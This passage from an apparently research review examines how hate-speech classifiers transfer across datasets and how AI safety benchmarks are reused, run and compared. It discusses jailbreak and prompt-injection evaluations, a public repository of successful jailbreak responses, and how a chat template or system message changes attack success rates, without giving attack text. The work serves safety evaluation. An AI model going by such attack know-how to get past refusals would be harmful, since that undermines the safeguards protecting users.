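The classifier is equally good at telling hateful posts from harmless ones in every row. Its F1 would still fall by 62 points if it were moved from a balanced dataset to one with 1% hate speech, even though everything it had learned carried over. The fall matters to a platform because its moderators would have to read six harmless posts for every hateful one among those flagged. The false-positive rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.8% for half of the flagged posts to be hateful at 1% prevalence.

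*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) identifies class imbalance as the decisive factor in transfer across languages. It used a dataset in English, French and Arabic in which harmless posts were the minority, at 11.8%, 20.4% and 27.3% of the test posts. With only three languages, the effect of imbalance is hard to separate from other differences between them. But the arithmetic makes the general point plausible, which is a reason to report recall and false-positive rates alongside F1.

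### Training on many datasets at once

If each dataset covers a narrow part of the problem, a classifier trained on many of them might cover more of it. Antypas and Camacho-Collados tested this simple form of accumulation. They collected 13 datasets, including Davidson's, Founta's, HatEval and HateXplain. They removed non-English posts, posts from platforms other than Twitter and near-duplicates, and reduced all labels to "hate" and "not hate". This left 83,230 tweets, 33% of them hateful.

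They trained four language models: BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and two models adapted to Twitter, BERTweet and TimeLMs. They trained each model on single datasets and on all the datasets combined. To separate the effect of more varied data from that of more data, they also trained each model on a sample of the combined data the same size as that model's best single dataset. They tested on 12 of the 13 datasets because the other had no harmless tweets. The table gives the average macro-F1.

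| Model | Best single dataset | Mixed sample of equal size | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| TimeLMs | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| BERT | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 |

Every model did better with the combined data, even at equal size. The training sets in the middle column contained about 1,100 to 5,300 tweets, compared with 58,213 in the last column. Most of BERTweet's gain came from the variety of the data, while the other three models gained more from the additional quantity.

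However, a single dataset had a large influence on the equal-size result. It contains tweets about prejudice against East Asians during the pandemic, and 97% of its labelled tweets are hateful. Classifiers trained on the best single datasets scored between 10 and 20 on it, while those trained on the mixed samples, which included some of its tweets, scored around 50. A program that calls everything hateful would also score 49. Without this dataset, the averages from the published scores look like this:

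| Model | Best single dataset | Mixed sample of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 62.4 | 70.0 |
| TimeLMs | 65.7 | 65.4 |
| RoBERTa | 63.9 | 63.6 |
| BERT | 60.6 | 62.5 |

The advantage disappears for two of the four models. The mixed samples also had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, unlike the single datasets, so variety was not the only difference. The gain from using all the data is more reliable, because TimeLMs still improves by about five points without the East Asian dataset.

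A more basic limit is that the combined training data included posts from every dataset used in the test. A classifier trained this way may have learned the labelling conventions of 12 datasets rather than a general concept of hate speech. To check this, Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected new tweets from two days in 2022 devoted to women's rights and to opposing homophobia. Models trained on the mixed samples did best here too. RoBERTa scored 78.3 with the mixed sample, compared with 53.8 with the best single dataset. The result is encouraging, but the test was far too small to settle the question. It had only 171 usable tweets, labelled by one annotator, and only 20 were hateful, so misclassifying one hateful tweet changes recall by five percentage points.

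In a larger comparison, Dang and colleagues trained the same multilingual model on a mix of seven datasets and then on all sixteen in their collection. The smaller mix contained no Spanish. With all sixteen, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 79.0 on the Spanish part of HatEval, from 48.0 to 71.9 on another Spanish dataset, and from 54.0 to 91.9 on Davidson's English tweets. In this study, training on posts from the dataset being tested helped far more than training on several other datasets. The gain on Davidson's tweets arose partly because the researchers counted merely offensive tweets as hateful, which a classifier could hardly learn from data labelled differently.

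Pooling therefore helps, especially when the pool contains data similar to the test data. This finding is useful for building one classifier for several known purposes, but it is weaker evidence of how the classifier will perform on a platform that nobody has sampled.

### A random day on Twitter

*HateDay* tested classifiers under conditions much closer to those on a real platform. Its researchers started with all 375 million tweets posted over 24 hours starting on 21 September 2022. They randomly sampled 20,000 original tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, 240,000 in all. On average, 0.7% were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

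For comparison, they used pooled academic datasets in each language and HateCheck, the set of short sentences written to test specific abilities. They tested the most downloaded open-source models for each language, two general language models, and Perspective API, which scores each text for attacks on identity.

The measure was average precision, which scores how well a classifier ranks posts from most to least likely to be hateful. It averages the precision at each hateful post in the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random ranking scores about the same as the share of posts that are hateful. Across all models, languages and countries, the average score was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

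| Language | Best open-source model, academic data | Best open-source model, random tweets | Perspective, academic data | Perspective, random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 25.8% | 5.8% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 38.2% | 9.0% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| French | 35.7% | 16.0% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| German | 64.3% | 19.3% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Indonesian | 90.2% | 3.5% | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 18.7% | 3.1% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
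| Spanish | 54.9% | 11.6% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Turkish | 32.1% | 1.9% | 31.4% | 6.5% |

Low prevalence probably explains a good part of the fall. A random ranking would score under 1% on most of the random samples, so even 9.4% is much better than chance. But the fall ranges from two points for Perspective in French to 87 points for the best open-source model in Indonesian, so other causes must matter too.

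Perspective did better than the open-source models on random tweets in seven of the eight languages, including Turkish, which it does not officially support, and nearly tied with them in German. On the academic data, the open-source models did better in five languages, but in four of those Perspective did better on the random tweets. A researcher who chose an Indonesian classifier by its academic score would have picked the one that did much worse on random tweets. *HateDay* attributes Perspective's advantage to its design, which aims at performance on unseen data. The open-source models may also have been trained on some of the academic datasets, which would have raised their scores on them.

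Nigeria is the one clear exception among the country samples. An open-source classifier developed for Nigeria scored 30.9% on Nigerian tweets, while Perspective scored 8.6%. The guidelines for *HateDay* drew partly on the definition and instructions behind that classifier's training data, so it may have transferred better because the definitions matched. In India, Perspective scored 42.9%, far ahead of an open-source model at 7.8%. In the United States, Perspective scored 12.3% and the best open-source model scored 9.8%. Perspective scored 9.1% in Kenya, for which the researchers found no open-source model.

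Some false alarms were offensive tweets that attacked no group, which made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample. Such tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, so even occasionally mistaking them for hate produces many false alarms. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hateful language to report it.

They also compared the groups that academic datasets cover with the groups that hateful tweets attacked. The closer the match, the better the best classifier performed, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples. The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance. English has more datasets than any other language, yet its scores were among the lower ones for European languages. Twelve samples are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from more data, but they don't support the idea that more datasets automatically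 lead to better detection.

Political hate was the most notable gap. Academic datasets often neglect it, although it made up as much as 66% of hateful tweets (in German). This gap in coverage is partly a difference in definitions. *HateDay* counted a tweet calling the Greens vermin as hateful, but a dataset whose definition of hate covers only characteristics such as race and religion would label it merely offensive. A classifier trained on that dataset would be following its definition if it did the same.

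The scores for single languages are also uncertain, because the English sample had only about 80 hateful tweets and the Kenyan sample had 31. All the data also came from one platform on one day. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 540,000 tweets from the same day and defined hate speech by Twitter's own policy. They estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Again, the best available classifier did not combine high precision with high recall in any language, at any setting.

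Their analysis also shows that some ability to rank tweets carries over, since about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of the classifiers' rankings. That is too imprecise for automatic removal, but it lets human moderators find hate much faster than by reading tweets at random. The researchers estimate that moderators using such rankings could prevent 80% of exposure to hate in English at a cost of about 1.3% of the platform's annual revenue.

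### What newer methods take from the old datasets

Many of the classifiers described so far learned mainly from labelled posts. Large language models can classify posts without specific training, which could make these older datasets unnecessary. The research from 2026 suggests that the datasets remain useful, though much less than before for some tasks.

*From Specialization to Generalization* uses the old data most directly, combining 36 English datasets with about 650,000 examples to train a language model called HIPPO. It uses instruction tuning, which turns each example into a question, such as whether a text is hateful or which group it attacks, and an answer. The model can then learn from datasets with different labels without forcing them into one scheme. On 17 tasks from nine datasets, HIPPO averaged 70.3, compared with 68.0 for separate models trained on each dataset and 55.3 for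 GPT5-mini, a commercial model with no such training.

To measure how much of this was transfer, the researchers retrained the model nine times, leaving out one of the test datasets each time. The model averaged 56.4 on the datasets it had not seen, compared with 50.4 for the same model with no hate speech training. About 30% of the gain from training therefore remained when a dataset's own examples were missing. On six of the 17 tasks, training on other datasets made the model worse.

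For six of the seventeen tasks, the other datasets didn't fully cover the question. On the remaining eleven, the published scores average 56.0 without training, 63.7 after training that left out the test dataset and 70.2 after training that included it, so more than half of the gain carried over. Datasets therefore add up to some extent when they cover the same question.

*xList-Hate* relies much less on the old data. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group or calls for violence. A decision tree, a short chain of rules learned from an older dataset, then uses the answers to classify the post. The researchers measured performance with AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the share of hateful posts in a dataset doesn't directly affect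 the score.

On datasets that the tree had not learned from, the checklist did better in nearly every case than simply asking whether the post was hate speech. For one 27-billion-parameter model, it raised AUC on HateXplain from 0.605 to 0.802. The checklist did less well against ordinary training. The researchers trained eight language models on each of three datasets and tested them on the others, and the checklist had the higher average in eight of the 24 cases. It kept a larger share of its original score in most cases, but a method can do that by having a lower original score.

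The same experiments show that the effect of an old dataset depends on the model trained on it. Measuring Hate Speech is a set of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. BERT trained on it averaged an AUC of 0.742 on four other datasets. Mistral-24B, a much larger language model, averaged 0.788 on the same four with no further training and 0.910 after training on Measuring Hate Speech. Mistral-24B's gain is good evidence that one team's labels can help with other teams' data. But after training on HateXplain instead, it averaged 0.658 on other datasets, which was worse than with no further training. The seven other language models did better with HateXplain, so this may have been a failed training run.

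Another way to avoid old datasets is to give a current language model a written definition. *To Jev or Not?* tested GPT-6 Sol this way on four datasets and compared it with DistilBERT, a small version of BERT trained in the usual way.

| Test dataset | GPT-6 Sol with a definition | DistilBERT trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written to fool classifiers | 89.7 | 80.3 |
| HateXplain | 77.6 | 80 to 82 |
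| Measuring Hate Speech | 68.2 | 80 to 82 |
| HateCheck | 97.6 | no training data |

GPT-6 Sol did better than DistilBERT on the invented posts and worse on the two sets of real ones. DistilBERT lost that advantage when tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Trained on Measuring Hate Speech, it scored 42.9 on the posts written to fool classifiers and 27.3 on HateCheck, a loss of up to 54 points. For a platform with no labelled posts of its own, GPT-6 Sol is therefore a much better starting point than a small classifier trained on somebody else's dataset.

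The definition itself did not consistently improve results. The researchers compared results with and without it only for smaller models, in 28 combinations of model and dataset. With the definition, agreement with the labels improved significantly in eight, worsened in eight and showed no clear change in twelve. Yet the definition changed up to 28% of a model's answers. Labels often depart from a dataset's stated definition, so agreement may sometimes have fallen because the model followed the definition and the annotators had not.

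Splitting the definition into separate questions rarely helped either. It improved results in six of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11, with no significant improvement for GPT-6 Sol or its smaller relative GPT-5.6 Luna. This seems to conflict with the results of *xList-Hate*, but *xList-Hate* learned from labelled posts how to combine the answers, while *To Jev or Not?* used fixed rules. The old labels may be why the checklist worked, though the two studies also used different models and measures.

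Other researchers replace or supplement human labels with machine labels. Dang and colleagues had four language models label web texts, and trained a small program on seven human-labelled datasets to decide how much to trust each model. A small language model averaged 54.8 after training on the human labels alone, 63.1 on the machine labels and 65.4 on both. For a larger model, adding the machine labels raised the score only from 76.1 to 76.7. *PersonaHate* (2026) uses machine-generated posts as well as machine labels. Its best classifiers scored above 70 on three of four existing datasets, even though those datasets label hate in different ways.

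Human-labelled data is becoming less necessary for training, but researchers still test all of these methods on older datasets. A high score on those datasets doesn't show how well a method would work on ordinary posts. When Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on their random tweets, it achieved high recall only with very low precision, much like the older classifiers.

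## Which datasets researchers cite, reuse and can run

Some abusive-language datasets stay in use for years. HIPPO was trained in 2026 on 36 pooled datasets, and Dang and colleagues still test models on the tweets that Davidson's team published in 2017. It is less clear how much the newer safety prompt datasets are used, partly because people mean several different things by "used".

### Citing, testing, copying and maintaining

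Suppose one group publishes a dataset of 200 prompts about privacy, and a second group cites it in the introduction to a paper. The citation doesn't show that anyone opened the file. A paper that cites the dataset as a bad example also raises its citation count as much as a paper that praises it.

A third group runs a new model on the 200 prompts and reports an attack success rate. Readers can compare this result with the earlier one if the settings and the judge were also the same. But a group can run the test without checking that its prompts are sound. If the flatmate prompt is so vague that a harmless answer counts as harmful, the same problem will affect every later model's result, and researchers can keep publishing results without anyone noticing.

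A fourth group copies 50 of the prompts into a larger dataset. This saves it from writing new ones, but it also adopts the first group's view that a model should refuse them. If it rechecks the prompts, drops the bad ones and names their source, it improves on the earlier work. If it does none of this, a model that mishandles the flatmate prompt will lose points in both datasets, and readers may count the same observation twice.

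Maintaining a dataset means correcting mistakes, answering users' questions and updating the code when other software changes. This work produces no findings itself, but without it, later groups can't easily run or correct the dataset. A busy repository (the online folder that holds a project's code and data) may still have few users besides its makers.

### What developers tested on in 2024

For *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger and colleagues checked which open datasets developers had run. They started with the 50 highest-ranked entries as of 25 July 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The entries came from 29 model releases, all by companies.

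| What the release documents contained | Releases out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Some safety results in numbers | 16 |
| Results on at least one open safety dataset | 13 |
| Results on the developer's own undisclosed data | 11 |
| Results on undisclosed data only | 3 |
| No safety results | 13 |

GPT-4o, then the strongest model on the list, was among the models released without safety results. Its announcement mentioned safety measures but gave no figures. Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3 were the three whose safety results relied entirely on undisclosed data. Nobody outside those companies can repeat these results or test another model on the same prompts, so later researchers have very little to build on.

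The 29 releases used only 14 open datasets in total, and six of those appeared in only one release. Google's Gemma 2 alone used seven of the 14. Only two datasets appeared in more than three releases. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, appeared in eight, and BBQ, which tests for social bias in answers to questions, appeared in six. Developers often presented TruthfulQA as a test of ability rather than safety, so even this overlap is partly accidental.

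The five most popular datasets date from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the datasets in the review appeared in 2023 or later. Two of the five, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, contain openings of texts for a model to continue. Röttger and colleagues point out that people don't use chatbots this way and that newer datasets could replace these two.

Fourteen of 144 datasets is about a tenth, but that comparison is slightly unfair to the developers, because the catalogue runs to December 2024 and includes datasets released after the models, as well as a few used only for training. Even out of the 85 datasets that existed by the end of 2023, 14 would be about one in six.

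The obstacle to accumulation is that the 29 developers chose different datasets, so most pairs of models had few or no safety tests in common. Using few datasets is not a problem in itself, since readers could have compared every model with every other if all the developers had run the same 14.

Benchmark suites, which run many tests together, could in principle solve this. Röttger and colleagues examined nine popular suites, six general and three devoted to safety, and found 26 open safety datasets in them. Seventeen of these appeared in only one suite, three in two, five in three, and TruthfulQA in four. The TrustLLM suite used 11 of the 26, including five that no other suite used.

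The suites also cover different risks. TrustLLM tests for harmful instructions, bias and moral values. Unlike another suite, the Evaluation Harness, it does not test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or knowledge of chemical weapons. Still, the suites are less fragmented in practice than 17 out of 26 suggests. A suite typically puts many models through the same tests, so a dataset in one widely used suite may yield more comparable results than a dataset in five separate release reports.

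### What developers report now

The 2024 evidence is old for this field, but later surveys don't suggest that developers have since settled on a common set of safety tests. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, checked which of nine shared tests of safety and related qualities developers had reported for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the results were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the tests, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals). Nearly all leading developers reported results on the same few tests of general ability, so they are able to agree on shared tests.

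As Stanford HAI notes, the empty entries don't mean that the companies skipped safety testing, because they also run internal tests. The list of nine tests also leaves out any other public tests that developers chose. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports on BBQ, which is on the list, and on two tests that aren't. One is MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure. The other is an external benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

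Most of the card's safety results come from other tests, including Anthropic's own "standard set of safety evaluations", which covers harmful and harmless requests, longer conversations, child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and elections. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the card, and outside testers contributed some. An earlier Anthropic card similarly combines BBQ with in-house tests of harmful requests, harmless requests and longer conversations.

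In-house tests also change between releases. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated the suite behind its tests of longer conversations to keep up with new methods of attack, which a fixed test would miss. Scores from before and after the update therefore come from different tests. Anthropic can rerun its older models on the new version, but outsiders can do so only if it publishes the prompts. A safety team may have good reason to keep some prompts private, because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, to pass a test whose prompts are public.

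Of these datasets, BBQ comes closest to a continuous public record. It appeared in six of the 29 releases in 2024, in three of the nine suites, and in an Anthropic card two years later. In principle, researchers could use it to follow one narrow question across several years and companies, although one company's cards can't represent the whole industry.

In a broader survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. The scores ran from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand what the developer had done. The seven topics included bias, privacy and environmental impact. "Sensitive content", which includes hate speech and violence, received the most consistent attention.

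Several companies began reporting on bias in less detail. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the survey. One interviewee at a developer called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The overall trend is less clear. The average bias score was 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024 and 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the following quarter, when only 11 models came out. The average probably depends a good deal on which companies release models in a given quarter.

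Reuel and colleagues also scored 248 sources from after the models' release, most of them by outsiders. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, compared with 0.77 for developers. Much of that gap probably arises because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these topics, whereas a developer's report could score zero on any topic it left out. The scores also measure detail rather than shared methods, so a developer that invents a new test and describes it fully can score 3 even if nobody else ever runs it.

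*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of reported results, with 101,955 from 635 benchmarks of all kinds. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, either only the developer or only outsiders had reported results, so developer and outside results could not be compared. Developers were the only source for just 0.8% of pairs on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for AI agents.

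Most of what is publicly known about models' scores on shared safety tests seems to come from outsiders. The 0.8% figure may exaggerate their role, because the collection imports many results from leaderboards and testing software. A single leaderboard can supply hundreds of results at once, while a number in a long system card is harder to import.

### Copying old prompts into new datasets

Dataset makers reuse each other's work much more than developers do. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. One of them, QHarm, comes entirely from an earlier Anthropic dataset. Other makers expanded a sample of old prompts with templates or text from a language model. Most of the 144 datasets have licences that allow free reuse, but 15 had no licence, which leaves their legal position unclear.

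*SafetyPrompts* treats the rise as a sign that the field is maturing, which is partly right. Copying is better evidence of attention than citing, because researchers have to open the file and choose items from it. Copying also frees them to work on what is new in their own dataset.

But part of the rise can be explained more simply by the growing number of datasets to copy prompts from. By the catalogue's counts, 42 safety datasets existed at the start of 2023 and 85 at the start of 2024. That number doubled while the share of new datasets that copied prompts rose by about two and a half times, so researchers may have become only a little more inclined to reuse old work.

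Copying prompts between datasets also makes it harder to tell whether one test confirms another. Researchers could remove shared prompts before comparing scores, but reworded prompts are hard to spot unless the dataset makers recorded where each one came from.

When abusive-language datasets are combined, errors in one can affect classifiers trained on the whole pool. Antypas and Camacho-Collados included HateXplain in their pool two years before reviewers judged 335 of its labels problematic. Any mislabelled HateXplain tweets in the pool had already helped to train the combined classifiers, and correcting the dataset afterwards would not correct those classifiers.

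Safety prompt datasets are more likely to pass on a narrow view of what misuse looks like. Researchers wrote many of the prompts themselves, and very few of the 144 datasets contain real conversations between users and models. Five universities and institutes each contributed to at least 12 of the datasets. English is the only language in 113 of them, and the one dataset that covers 106 languages uses machine translation from English. A new dataset that samples from these will usually have the same gaps, even if its makers choose carefully.

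The copying counts as accumulation only if the makers checked what they copied. The review reports how many datasets sampled from older ones, but not how many of their makers retested, corrected or rejected old items. The evidence therefore shows that prompts are accumulating, but not whether researchers are also learning more about those prompts, such as which ones are ambiguous or too easy.

### Whether the code runs

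Using another team's benchmark unchanged usually requires running that team's code. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code for 31 safety benchmarks published between ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024. The benchmarks covered prompt injection, jailbreaks and hallucination (a model's tendency to produce false statements that sound correct). For comparison, the researchers collected 382 other papers on the same topics from four reading lists on the code-sharing site GitHub.

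Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently installed each benchmark and tried to run its example scripts on a powerful server. If a benchmark still didn't work after four hours, they recorded it as not runnable. Where their results differed, the better one counted. The testing took more than 220 hours of work. The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Topic | Benchmarks | Ran unmodified | Ran after changes | Did not run | No code to run |
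|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 31 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 7 |

The testers could run scripts from 68% of the benchmarks, and 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification. The most common faults were mismatched software library versions and file paths that existed only on the author's computer.

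Chu and colleagues also write that 61% of the benchmark repositories require modifications before they can run, but only nine of the 31, or 29%, ran after modification. The 61% counts every benchmark outside the 39% that ran as published, including three that never ran and seven that had no code, four of which had no public repository. Of the 24 benchmarks with code, half ran as published. That is still a poor record for software meant to let others repeat a test, but it is better than the 39% for all 31 benchmarks.

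Getting a working benchmark to finish its example took about two hours on average, including the script's running time. Chu and colleagues surveyed 42 researchers with experience in the field, and 32 said they would spend less than two hours finding out whether an optional repository was usable. An ordinary user would therefore probably give up on some of the 21 benchmarks counted as runnable before getting them to run.

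Better instructions would help researchers run the benchmarks. Only five of the 31 had a flawless installation guide, four had one that worked but left out the software versions, and 14 had one with problems. Nineteen explained how their data was organised.

Even so, the benchmarks compared well with other research in the area. Of the benchmark papers, 87% had a public repository, compared with 44% of the others. Their code averaged 5.9 out of 10 on Pylint, a program that checks code for errors and style, slightly higher than the 5.2 for other papers. Benchmark makers also updated their code about twice as often, evidently because they expect others to use the benchmarks.

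The study found no significant improvement over time in code quality or in whether the code ran. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because only two of the benchmarks came from the first half of 2023 and three from the second half of 2024. Installation guides did become more common.

Changes that users make to get a benchmark working can also affect the results. Of the 27 benchmarks with repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library, which changed its commands in version 1.0. The change caused problems for six of them. Four used the old commands without saying which version they needed, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version would work. One tester rewrote the commands according to OpenAI's instructions, while the other added code to translate between old and new commands or altered the library itself. Both got the benchmarks to run. Two papers could likewise repair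 a benchmark in different ways and report results under the same benchmark name without mentioning the repairs. The different repairs may lead to different scores, but Chu and colleagues didn't measure this.

The researchers also looked for guidance on responsible use and found it in only 6% of the benchmarks. JailbreakBench, a widely cited collection of jailbreaks, has a companion repository with 1,803 responses from attacked models. It labels 940 of them as successful jailbreaks, including phishing instructions and defamatory articles, and anyone can download them without seeing a warning. Chu and colleagues regard this as a safety risk. Open access also lets other teams score the stored responses with a different judge without repeating the attacks. Adding a warning would not interfere with this reuse, but restricting access would make it harder.

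Repeating a published result requires the original settings as well as working code. In the *Evaluation Cards* collection, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of an answer or the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside party, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers' entries included none. Some settings may have been lost when the researchers imported the results, so the original documents could be more complete.

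### Which benchmarks researchers cite

Chu and colleagues also examined why researchers adopt one benchmark rather than another. There is no central record of which benchmarks people run, so they used each paper's citations per day since its release as a proxy, excluding self-citations.

The strongest pattern was that benchmarks with a prominent author tended to be cited at a much higher rate. The study measured prominence by the highest h-index among a paper's authors (a researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each). The correlation between this number and the citation rate was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two put the papers in exactly the same order. Benchmarks with a prominent author did not have better code by the study's measures.

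Papers with runnable code had a significantly higher citation rate than papers without code (p = 0.004), but only seven papers had no code. Benchmarks that ran unmodified were also cited at a clearly higher rate than papers without code, while those that needed changes were not. The study found no significant difference in citation rate between runnable and broken code, or between code that needed changes and code that didn't. These results support the advice to publish working code, but provide little evidence of how many citations a researcher loses by publishing code with faults.

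Neither code quality, as measured by Pylint and similar tools, nor the frequency of updates had a significant correlation with citations. But with so few papers and a strict correction for the number of comparisons, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. In the survey, 20 of the 42 researchers said better code makes them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said it makes no difference. The 20 may have been thinking mainly of whether the code works, or may have given the answer that seemed more respectable.

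None of these correlations shows a cause. Chu and colleagues suggest that well-known researchers may attract attention because of their reputation, do better work, or both, but their data can't separate these explanations. Popularity could also lead to runnable code rather than result from it, since a popular benchmark has more users to report faults and its makers have more reason to fix them.

Citations are also an uncertain measure of use, because they agree only moderately with other signs of interest. The correlation between benchmarks' citation rates and GitHub star rates was 0.47, so many benchmarks ranked quite differently on the two. Finding out which benchmarks researchers build on would require reading the citing papers and recording which ran the test, which copied its prompts and which only mentioned it.

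## Why scores from different safety tests are hard to compare

Two groups can run the same benchmark and still get scores that may not be comparable. The 7% attack success rate in the invented privacy test depends on the model, but also on which prompts the group used, how it set up the model, how many times it tried each prompt, who or what judged the responses, and how the group combined the judgments. Changing any of these other factors can change the score even if the model stays the same.

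### The choice of prompts

Most tests of harmful requests are small, typically 100 to 500 prompts according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026). Among popular datasets, HarmBench has 400 prompts, StrongREJECT has 313, and JBB-Behaviors and MaliciousInstruct have 100 each. Researchers often run only part of a dataset, sometimes as few as 40 or 50 prompts, and many don't explain how they chose them. A group that keeps only the requests that models refuse most reliably will report lower attack success than a group that runs the full set.

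Researchers often test on subsets of a dataset because some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of model queries for a single prompt. But Beyer and colleagues argue that this only shifts the work to later groups, who must rerun older methods on their own subset before they can compare results. Some datasets also overlap. For example, JBB-Behaviors shares prompts with AdvBench, an older set of 520 prompts, so scores on the two are not independent.

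Datasets also differ in how harmful their prompts are. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues wrote to compare 17 attack methods. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts without any attack, so a high score on this dataset may partly reflect reasonable answers to harmless questions.

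### Differences that chance can explain

Suppose one model has an attack success rate of 10% and another has 16%, each on 100 prompts. If the prompts are a random sample of those the group could have used, the standard error of the difference follows from a formula that Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 100) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

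A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed difference of 6 points.

| Prompts per model | Observed difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 points | about −3 to +15 |
| 1,000 | 6 points | about +3 to +9 |

With 100 prompts, the second model could be much less safe than the first or slightly safer. With 1,000, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. At these rates, a group would need about 240 prompts per model for the confidence interval on the difference to exclude zero.

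The first interval may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, report that this kind of formula usually understates uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. Related prompts can also make the interval too narrow, because 20 prompts made from one template amount to far fewer than 20 independent observations. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

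Researchers can also narrow the interval without adding prompts by comparing the two models prompt by prompt. Suppose seven of the 100 prompts succeed against both models, three only against the first and nine only against the second. The rates are still 10% and 16%, but the interval shrinks to about −1 to +13 because the seven shared successes no longer add to the uncertainty. Averaging several answers to each prompt also narrows it. On a coding test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that averaging cut the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2. Later groups can make paired comparisons only if earlier ones publish their result for each prompt, not just an overall percentage.

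Beyer and colleagues re-examined part of the evidence for a claim by Guan and others that OpenAI's o1 was better than earlier models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. On XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon, o1 responded properly to 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 222. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. Beyer and colleagues estimated these counts from a chart and didn't use a paired test, which might have been more sensitive. They accept the overall finding because it rests on larger internal datasets that outsiders can't use.

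Small tests can still detect large differences. If the two rates were 10% and 60%, the interval for the difference on 100 prompts would run from about 39 to 61 points. But researchers often use the same small datasets to rank models only a few points apart, usually without error bars. Yu and colleagues found that 198 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed mention uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer.

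### How the model is set up

Before a model sees a prompt, software wraps it in a chat template, which is hidden text that marks where each speaker's turn begins. The software may also add a system message with standing instructions. Beyer and colleagues varied such details while running one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with the same 100 HarmBench prompts.

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
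| Reference setup | 77% |
| A different chat template | 85% |
| Model stored with less precise numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A paper could report any of these as the result for Llama 3.1 8B. With only 100 prompts, chance could explain a gap like 77% versus 71%, but not the 30-point drop without the system message.

Scores also vary when the setup stays fixed, because models choose their words partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always give the same answer, it changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences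 in hardware calculations and to inconsistency in the judge.

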